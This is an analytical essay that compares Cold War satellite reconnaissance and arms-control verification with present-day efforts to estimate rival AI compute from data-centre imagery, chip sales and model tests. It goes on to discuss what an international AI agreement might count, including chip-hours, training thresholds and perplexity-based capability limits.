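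Two years later, the budget director, Kermit Gordon, showed in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* how little the size of the force depended on the threat. McNamara's test was whether American forces could retaliate by killing 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. Under expected conditions in 1969, they could do so without any Minuteman missiles. Under pessimistic assumptions, 950 Minutemen would bring the figures to 29 and 50 percent, and 1,200 would raise them only to 32 and 53. Gordon wanted to slow the programme, but among the arguments against doing so he listed the difficulty of getting Congress and the public to accept a military budget with no further strategic build-up.

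The Air Force had wanted far more Minuteman missiles. Gilpatric recalls in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that it first talked of several thousand and later came down to 2,000. He thought its leaders were partly worried about the Navy, which was ahead with its submarine missiles. When the labour secretary, Arthur Goldberg, visited missile sites to settle strikes, Air Force officers persuaded him to lobby the president for them, but Kennedy ignored the advice.

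Observation probably helped keep the number of American missiles down. McNamara told Kennedy that if the Soviets built more than even the pessimists expected, the United States would find out in time to respond. He therefore proposed enough factory capacity to make more than 60 Minutemen a month, instead of buying all the missiles the Air Force wanted. He would have found this plan much harder to justify if the United States had been unable to watch Soviet construction. But his main objection to the larger programmes depended little on satellites: they would cost about $10 billion more over five years and destroy few additional targets.

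The United States finished with 1,000 Minutemen, down from an earlier plan for 1,300. This restraint may have rested partly on a mistake, since American agencies were then underestimating the coming Soviet build-up. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. He also conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, which satellites could not photograph.

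### What Johnson said in Nashville

In March 1967 President Johnson told an audience in Nashville that space photography alone was worth ten times the $35 or $40 billion the country had spent on space, "because tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has" (quoted in Muszyński-Sulima's article). Johnson said earlier guesses had been far off, and that the United States had been building things it did not need to build and harbouring fears it did not need to harbour.

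Johnson's remark is good evidence that a president thought photographs had corrected earlier fears, but much weaker evidence that they led to fewer weapons being built. He was defending the cost of the space programme, and he did not name the unnecessary weapons or claim that anyone had cancelled them. The Air Force was then installing the last of its 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet force that Johnson could now count was also growing quickly, so the same satellites would soon give Americans new reasons to worry. His remark best fits the 1950s, when U-2 photographs helped Eisenhower refuse extra bombers.

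### Telling Moscow that its weakness was known

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, that American forces could strike back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He also said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value (*Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, 1961). According to Time magazine, Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. Gilpatric later said that it was meant to convince Moscow that the United States would stand firm over Berlin and to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces.

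The speech does not appear to have calmed the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev had threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which would have put Western access to Berlin in doubt. He dropped the deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. Six days after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the city.

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The case for blaming Gilpatric's speech is that it destroyed a useful bluff about Soviet missile strength. Khrushchev had always known he was behind, but now he knew that Washington knew it too and was willing to say so publicly. Long-range missiles would take years to build, while the Cuban plan provided for 40 launchers for shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities. The Soviet Union probably had only a few dozen operational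 ICBMs at the time.

But Khrushchev had other motives. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow the Cuban government. It had also put nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to Soviet territory. He also wanted a stronger position over Berlin. He would have been just as weak if Gilpatric had kept quiet, and public American budgets showed that the Minuteman programme would leave him further behind. The speech probably made a quick remedy more attractive, but it is hard to argue that Khrushchev would have left Cuba alone without it.

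American officials disagreed about how much the missiles mattered militarily. According to Prologue Magazine, McNamara thought they changed the strategic balance "not at all", while the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they did change it. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric describes the deployment as an important tactical step that would have complicated American policy on NATO and Berlin. These judgements about the missiles' likely effects cannot settle what Khrushchev hoped for.

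The earlier overestimate had also helped bring on the crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* argues that belief in the missile gap increased tension while it lasted and contributed to the American decision to put missiles in Europe. These included the missiles in Turkey, which were one of Khrushchev's grievances and which Kennedy secretly agreed to remove as part of the 1962 settlement. The correction of the overestimate may have given Khrushchev another grievance.

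The case that Gilpatric's speech caused the long Soviet build-up that followed is even weaker. Soviet builders had begun 18 ICBM complexes before December 1961, and most of that work must have been planned before he spoke. Moscow approved the much larger programmes of the mid-1960s in 1962 and 1963, after the speech but also after the United States had committed itself to hundreds of Minuteman missiles. The retreat from Cuba gave Moscow another reason to build. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again.

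### Launchers stood still while warheads multiplied

The launcher freeze of 1972 did not limit warheads, and both countries were developing missiles that could each aim several warheads at separate targets. The table compares launchers with warheads. The American warhead figures for 1979 are the launchers declared that year multiplied by typical loads of three warheads on a Minuteman III and about ten on a Poseidon submarine missile.

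| Force | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBMs, end of 1973 | 1,485 | 1,485 |
| Soviet ICBMs, end of 1987 | 1,392 | about 6,850 |
| US ICBMs, early 1970 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| US ICBMs, 1979 | 1,054 | about 2,150 |
| US submarine missiles, early 1970 | 656 | 656 |
| US submarine missiles, 1979 | 656 | about 5,100 |

The number of Soviet ICBM launchers fell by about 6 percent while their warheads increased more than fourfold. Harris explained in *Breakout*, a draft for the US arms control agency from about 1976, that negotiators are tempted to limit what they can verify, even when other things matter more to the balance. He warned that the protected indicators were becoming a smaller share of the important ones.

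But the 1972 freeze did not start this race, because the United States had put its first multiple-warhead missiles into service in 1970. In the mid-1960s Washington had sped up Poseidon as a hedge against a large Soviet missile defence and Soviet multiple warheads. McNamara told Johnson that analysts had seen no evidence of a Soviet multiple-warhead programme, but that they might not see one until about three years before the Soviets deployed it in strength. The dispute over the Tallinn sites sustained the fear of a large Soviet missile defence. Putting several warheads on one missile was also a cheap way to threaten more targets, and the Americans kept adding warheads after the 1972 ABM Treaty removed most of the reason to overwhelm Soviet defences.

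The launcher freeze probably did push both sides further toward multiple-warhead missiles, since a military that can't build new silos has more reason to put more warheads on the missiles in its existing ones. SALT II then limited the number of multiple-warhead missiles and the number of warheads on each type. The Soviet SS-18, for example, could have carried more than ten warheads but generally stayed at its limit of ten. The limits held fairly well where negotiators found something they could count, even without Senate approval of the treaty.

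Historians and political scientists disagree about whether such agreements calmed the rivalry or merely redirected it. John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that Nixon and Kissinger used SALT partly to limit Soviet missile numbers when Congress was reluctant to pay for more American missiles, while leaving the United States free to exploit its better technology. Brendan Green goes further in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), arguing that American leaders never fully trusted mutual deterrence to last, so they kept seeking an advantage, including through arms control. The National Security Archive (2021) takes a similar view of the middle Cold War, when both powers refused to be inferior and sought an edge.

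The warhead figures support Maurer and Green, but the satellites were still useful. A government that competes through accuracy and warheads but keeps its number of silos fixed is accepting a limit, and it can do so only if it can see that its rival is accepting the same limit.

### The cuts after 1987

Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Verification was close to a necessary condition, because Washington would not have signed without inspections, but the timing depended on a change of view in Moscow. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) explains that Soviet leaders had feared openness partly because it might lead their own citizens to doubt the system. Under Gorbachev, they came to think they needed less secrecy.

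Egel and Vaynman also use the INF Treaty to argue that arms control does not require good relations. The talks began in a tense period, and the two governments signed the treaty before Moscow admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. This is useful evidence that trust need not come first, but the talks succeeded only after Gorbachev came to power, so political change deserves much of the credit.

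Political change mattered even more in the early 1990s. According to NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, the American stockpile, including weapons in reserve, fell 29 percent, from 21,682 warheads in 1990 to 15,438 in 1994, although START did not take effect until December 1994. Many of the weapons cut were short-range ones that President George H. W. Bush withdrew in 1991. He could do so without a treaty because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Soviet Union was falling apart.

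Once in force, START helped to keep the cuts going when politics became less favourable. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Russia made all its required reductions on time in 1996, despite a bitter election, President Yeltsin's heart trouble and the dismissal of his security chief. By mid-1996 Moscow controlled 8,586 strategic warheads, down from 10,271 at the end of the Soviet Union, and the American total had fallen from 10,563 to 8,106. Verification seems to have helped make reductions mutual and steady more than it made either side want them. The end of New START suggests that verification could not sustain reductions once political interest had gone.

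### Whether satellites made crises rarer

John Lewis Gaddis makes the best-known case that openness had a calming effect. In *The Long Peace* (1987) he described a "reconnaissance satellite regime", in which both powers accepted being watched, and suggested that it might rival nuclear weapons in importance. Satellites made a surprise attack harder to prepare. Muszyński-Sulima supports the argument with evidence from the early 1950s, when Washington knew very little about Soviet forces and some American generals and commentators argued for striking before the Soviet Union grew too strong. President Truman's journals suggest that he considered such a strike.

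Accurate knowledge could also make an attack more tempting. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff circulated a study of a limited first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. The low Soviet missile count had removed a reason for American fear, but it also made such a strike look feasible. Kennedy never ordered one.

The Cuban missile crisis came more than two years after the first successful satellite photographs. A U-2 found the missiles on 14 October 1962, which set off the crisis but also gave Kennedy a week to consider his response before he announced the discovery. American aircraft later helped to end the crisis by photographing the missiles on ships as they left. In September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

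Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, looked for a general effect across pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They measured how often each pair had a serious militarised dispute, meaning one that involved force or the threat of it and killed many people. Such disputes were significantly less likely if either the possible attacker or the possible target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did.

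In an article for the Lowy Institute, they explain why satellite reconnaissance might keep the peace. A spy's discovery is useful only while it stays secret, which tempts a government to exploit it in an attack, whereas a satellite works even when everyone knows about it. An attacker that knows it is being watched cannot count on surprise, and a state that expects warning has less reason to strike first. They write that the result holds after they allow for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. The article gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

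States that own satellites differ from other states in many ways that are hard to control for. The first three, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, all had nuclear weapons before they had reconnaissance satellites, which is an obvious alternative explanation for why they avoided large wars with each other. The measure also leaves out much of what made the Cold War dangerous. The Cuban crisis killed very few people, so it would presumably not count as a high-casualty dispute. A fall in wars also would not show that anyone bought fewer weapons. The study is reasonable evidence that satellites discourage surprise attacks, but it cannot show how much they calmed the Soviet-American rivalry.

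In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine even though satellites had shown its army gathering. Gartzke and Early argue that satellites still made aggression less useful, because Ukrainian forces could see where the Russians were preparing to strike. That may be true of the fighting, but satellites did not prevent the invasion, and a government that expects to win without surprise has little reason to be deterred by them.

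## What outsiders can see of a rival's AI programme

An AI developer needs ideas, data, skilled people and compute (the capacity of AI chips, or the number of operations used to train or run a model). A rival can hide ideas, data and people in ordinary offices. Compute is harder to hide, because tens of thousands of chips need a large building, as much electricity as a small city, and cooling equipment. Outsiders gauging a rival's programme therefore usually start with its data centres, much as Corona's photo interpreters started with launch pads.

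### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes detailed estimates for the largest AI data centres. Its researchers find the sites through company announcements, news reports and earlier work, then study satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof; rows of backup generators beside it; and a nearby substation that connects it to the grid. Knowing what a company's other data centres look like speeds up the search. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they matched Amazon's in Indiana.

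Cooling is the most useful clue, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The researchers count the units in a photograph and calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

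total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's maximum power divided by the computing equipment's. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

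One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30 megawatts (MW) of cooling per tower, or 210.5 MW in all. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, less than one percent from the model's figure. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, which is plausible for a Google site, the computing equipment would draw about 191 MW and the whole building about 230 MW.

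The next step is to estimate the number of chips from the power, then convert that number to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. This unit expresses a stock of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance.

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The overheads cover the memory, ordinary processors and networking that support AI chips. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips alone by 1.74. The last number is an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which most of the largest training runs probably use.

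A photograph can't show which chips a building contains. Unless a company has disclosed them, the researchers assume that a new building has whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. This assumption can affect the estimate more than the count of cooling towers does. If the Omaha building contained only chips that draw 1,000 watts and match 2.5 H100s each, its 191 MW would support about 110,000 of them, or 274,000 H100-equivalents. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates only 199,000 for the entire 237 MW site, because it assumes a mix of Google's own chips, some several years old.

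### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI thinks that about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If so, when it estimates 200 MW, the true value should be between 143 and 280 MW about four times out of five. In the two cases where the researchers learned a site's actual cooling capacity, their model was almost exactly right. In other cases they could only compare the model's result with a second estimate, and it was between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. But they had used these reference values to tune the model, so the comparisons were not an independent test.

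The worst published error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for its size. They noticed the error because the figure was implausible, but they might have missed an error that only doubled the estimate.

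On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The range is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales. Coverage has grown quickly from about 15 percent in November 2025, when the project began with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Much of the remaining compute may be in smaller data centres or in countries that the researchers have not searched thoroughly, rather than hidden. Most sites in the database are still American, so coverage of any rival of the United States is probably well below 46 percent.

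### Checking what companies announce

Satellite pictures can also be used to check a builder's own claims. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman that would open by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares Khazna's press releases with pictures of the site. Khazna said it had broken ground, and a picture taken the day before the announcement supports this. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its new completion date, December 2026, was much more realistic.

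An analyst who relied on the first announcement would have counted the 100 MW more than a year too early. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress, so totals based on press releases will tend to be too high.

Aerial photographs exposed a breach of the rules at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but campaigners photographed 35 from a hired aircraft in the spring of 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. The site's power was harder to measure. Estimates based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW.

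The AI hardware researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking compute, because the number, type and power consumption of the chips are hard to extract. The Federation of American Scientists answers that pictures are still good for verifying construction and roughly estimating capacity. But it concedes that finding an unknown data centre from pictures alone may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Epoch AI's results since then suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power. They were right about chips, which Epoch AI mostly infers from sales.

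### Applying the method to China

The Chinese company Huawei has a large data-centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, found nearly identical three-storey buildings in its three zones. Those in the northern zone had few or no cooling towers, so they probably did not contain powerful AI chips. Anyone estimating the campus's AI capacity by counting buildings or floor space, as American analysts once did with Soviet bomber plants, would have included them.

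Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* looked for water vapour above the towers and for coloured ghosts around the fans, which appear when the blades move during an exposure, and concluded that three of the buildings were running. It then reduced the capacity to allow for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the area, and estimated that 170 MW was in use.

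The researchers inferred the chips from Huawei's estimated sales and estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. The table compares Horinger with three American sites, including Colossus 2, which has the most compute of any known site, and New Carlisle, which has the most power.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
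|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its compute. An analyst who estimated Horinger's compute from its power, assuming it used American chips, would get a figure about two and a half times too high. Even 7 percent may be an overestimate, because H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

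The method therefore works in China, at least for large sites, but there is less evidence to check the results against. Permits are harder to find there, and outsiders disagree even about total capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of Chinese data-centre capacity of all kinds differ by a factor of 15. Its own count is over 24 GW in more than 1,000 facilities. Outsiders can't fully check that figure either, because the research firm behind it, SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data.

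### Where the chain breaks

Companies often use data centres they don't own. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents nearly all of its capacity, which Everlyn and colleagues put at about a fifth of China's total. Chinese firms also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that American companies operate 48 percent of data-centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. Counting the data centres inside a country's borders is therefore a poor way to measure what its developers can use.

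The purpose of the chips is even harder to see. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company wants them for answering users and has no current plans to train models on them. The building would probably look much the same from above if they were used for training. A thermal satellite can show which parts of a site are hot, as the operator SatVu (2025) demonstrated at a bitcoin mine in Texas, but not what the chips are calculating.

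Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability. Suppose that each year developers find ways to get the same result with a third of the computation. After two years, a cluster of 10,000 chips could do what once took 90,000, but satellite images of it would show no change.

Smaller sites are also harder to find, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and a site with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container. In a test, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 MW and missed all four below. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

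Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is trying to conceal them. They note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This sets a rough but high upper limit on secret clusters, since a million H100s would almost match Colossus 2.

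A hidden site would also need power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, within the range of an aircraft carrier's reactors. A state might put the chips under the sea, though this would be slow and expensive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that such a site might escape notice once running, but satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably catch its construction or maintenance. Spreading a training run over many ordinary-looking clusters may be a more practical way to hide it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at this.

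### Testing the rival's published models

Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. A foreign government can run such a model on its own computers and give it tests that the developer has never seen. Cold War analysts rarely had the chance to test a working Soviet missile in this way.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. The developer's own paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Each estimate suits the interests of the side that made it, but they differ by only a few months, and a third party with enough chips can repeat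 the tests. In 1960, American agencies had no way to check their forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, which differed by a factor of four.

The tests also show that comparing data centres reveals little about capability, and an American who looked only at them would have underestimated Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months. Colossus 2 has almost 14 times the compute of Horinger, or nearly four doublings, which at that rate would put China more than two years behind, but the test results suggest a gap of well under one year. Both figures could be right, because Chinese developers can use several sites, rent chips abroad and learn from published research.

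Published weights set a minimum for what a rival can do. CAISI compares publicly released models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than eight months if developers in either country are holding back better ones. A developer could also stop publishing when its models became most worrying, and a rival would then lose its best evidence when it most needed it. Published weights also do not show what the developer is training now. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their research, an effect that tests of released Chinese models could not measure.

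### Guessing from silence and from large numbers

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and said it could not talk about them because of American export controls. DeepSeek had reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Wang gave no evidence, and his explanation made DeepSeek's silence count as support for his claim.

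SemiAnalysis soon estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation, but that only about 10,000 were H100s and many of the rest were weaker types. If so, Wang was close on the number but wrong about the type. DeepSeek may also have been telling the truth, because the chips a company uses for one training run are only part of what it owns. Purchase records or an inspection could have settled the matter, but satellite images could not have shown whether the chips were H100s or H800s. Insider testimony can also help. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discusses the company's computing infrastructure in unusual detail.

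On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that China was preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that Chinese officials had announced the same figure at a press event in January 2025. Some details may have been new, such as a requirement that at least 80 percent of the chips be Chinese. But even an accurate figure could mislead readers who took a plan almost a year and a half old for a sudden acceleration.

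The sum is also less alarming when spread over five years, at about $59 billion a year. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The dates of the official documents correct the first mistake, but analysts would need photographs of the sites and estimates of chip production to learn how much of the plan becomes working compute. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's chip output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of a crucial type of memory as China will make that year.

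This evidence does not show what China wants the compute for. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on industry and Beijing's policies have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Some of them still talk about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Americans who assume that every Chinese data centre serves a race to superintelligence may be mirror-imaging, but Zhipu's stated aim is a reason not to assume that none do.

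Chinese observers also have to guess about American AI. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). The fear may be justified, but counting American data centres would not help the researchers find out, because the answer depends on what American software can detect in satellite and radar data. A demonstration could correct an exaggerated fear, but the United States has little reason to offer one. If the software works, a demonstration would show China what to hide, and if it doesn't, the United States would lose any deterrent value it gets from China's doubt.

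## What an AI data exchange would declare and how it could be checked

Satellite photographs can show roughly how large a rival's data centres are, but not what the chips inside are doing. Satellites also couldn't show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, so the nuclear powers declared the numbers and let inspectors check some of them. Rival AI powers could try the same, but they would first have to agree on what to count.

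### Copies and chip-hours

Counting copies of an AI model would mean little, and a promise to destroy a model would be almost impossible to check. A missile leaves the factory once, carries a serial number and can be in only one place, so if its owner destroys it in front of inspectors, there is one fewer. Model weights are a file, so their owner can run copies on thousands of chips at once, or delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a drive in a safe.

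Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips may be used to train a model one week and answer users' questions the next. An AI agreement would therefore have to cover how chips are used over time as well as how many there are. The natural measure is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour.

The table compares four things that governments could declare.

| Unit | Can inspectors count it? | How could they check it? | How could a party game it? | How soon would it date? |
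|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and sites | Yes | Visits, cameras, sales records | Smuggle chips or rent them abroad | Slowly, though each chip achieves more every year |
| Large training runs | Yes, given an agreed threshold | Records, re-running samples | Split a run or stay just under the threshold | In a year or so |
| Measured capability | Yes, as a test score | Independent tests | Make a model do badly on purpose | In months |
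| Incidents | Only those someone notices | Outside evaluators, victims, staff | Look less hard | Slowly |

Chips are the easiest item in a declaration to count. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are increasingly able to link several sites for one training run.

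Thresholds for training runs have become outdated faster than regulators expected. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it backed a Californian AI bill, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

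Lowering the threshold makes inspection harder. An H100 chip running at a plausible 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed performs about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

chip-hours needed = total operations / (operations per second × 3,600)

A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million chip-hours, or five months on 10,000 chips. A run of 10²⁵ takes 3.5 million chip-hours, which is two weeks on 10,000 chips or five months on 1,000. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models, but it would also add many small sites that satellites probably can't find.

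Governments could instead declare what their models can do, but a test stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones score near the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam on which the best model scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which leaves little room for higher scores, and companies have stopped reporting their results. The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. But Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has recently grown almost twice as fast as before. At its estimated trend of 16.6 points a year, models would pass a limit set ten points above today's best score in about seven months.

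Incident reports would show what models do outside tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and report incidents. The number of reported incidents would be a poor basis for a limit, because a developer that watches its models closely will report more of them than one that doesn't. A government can also explain an incident away, as Moscow did for 13 years after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

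### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs would need safeguards in place before each step up, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports (Constantin, 2026). Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

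OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, they reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Perplexity covers only the first stage. If p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then

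loss = average of −ln p over all the pieces

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity is better. Pachocki wanted labs to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He also published OpenAI's own loss figures, even though they would show competitors where the company stood.

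Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the idea of shared measures and publishing Anthropic's loss curve in return. The curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Anthropic's best released model, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out. An outsider who tested only released models would have underestimated the company.

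But Kaplan thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The largest is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
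| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and computed these scores itself, but OpenAI's own curve shows the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal in the almost three years between them. Loss has fallen sharply since then, so a limit would be more restrictive now.

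This is a dispute over a counting rule, like SALT II's rule for multiple-warhead missiles. That rule erred on the high side, so there was little to gain by hiding warheads. Perplexity errs on the low side, because a low loss guarantees a certain level of capability, but a model may be more capable than its loss indicates. To copy SALT II, the labs would have to credit each pretrained model with the best score anyone had reached from a model with a similar loss, which would have given GPT-4o a score of 149.

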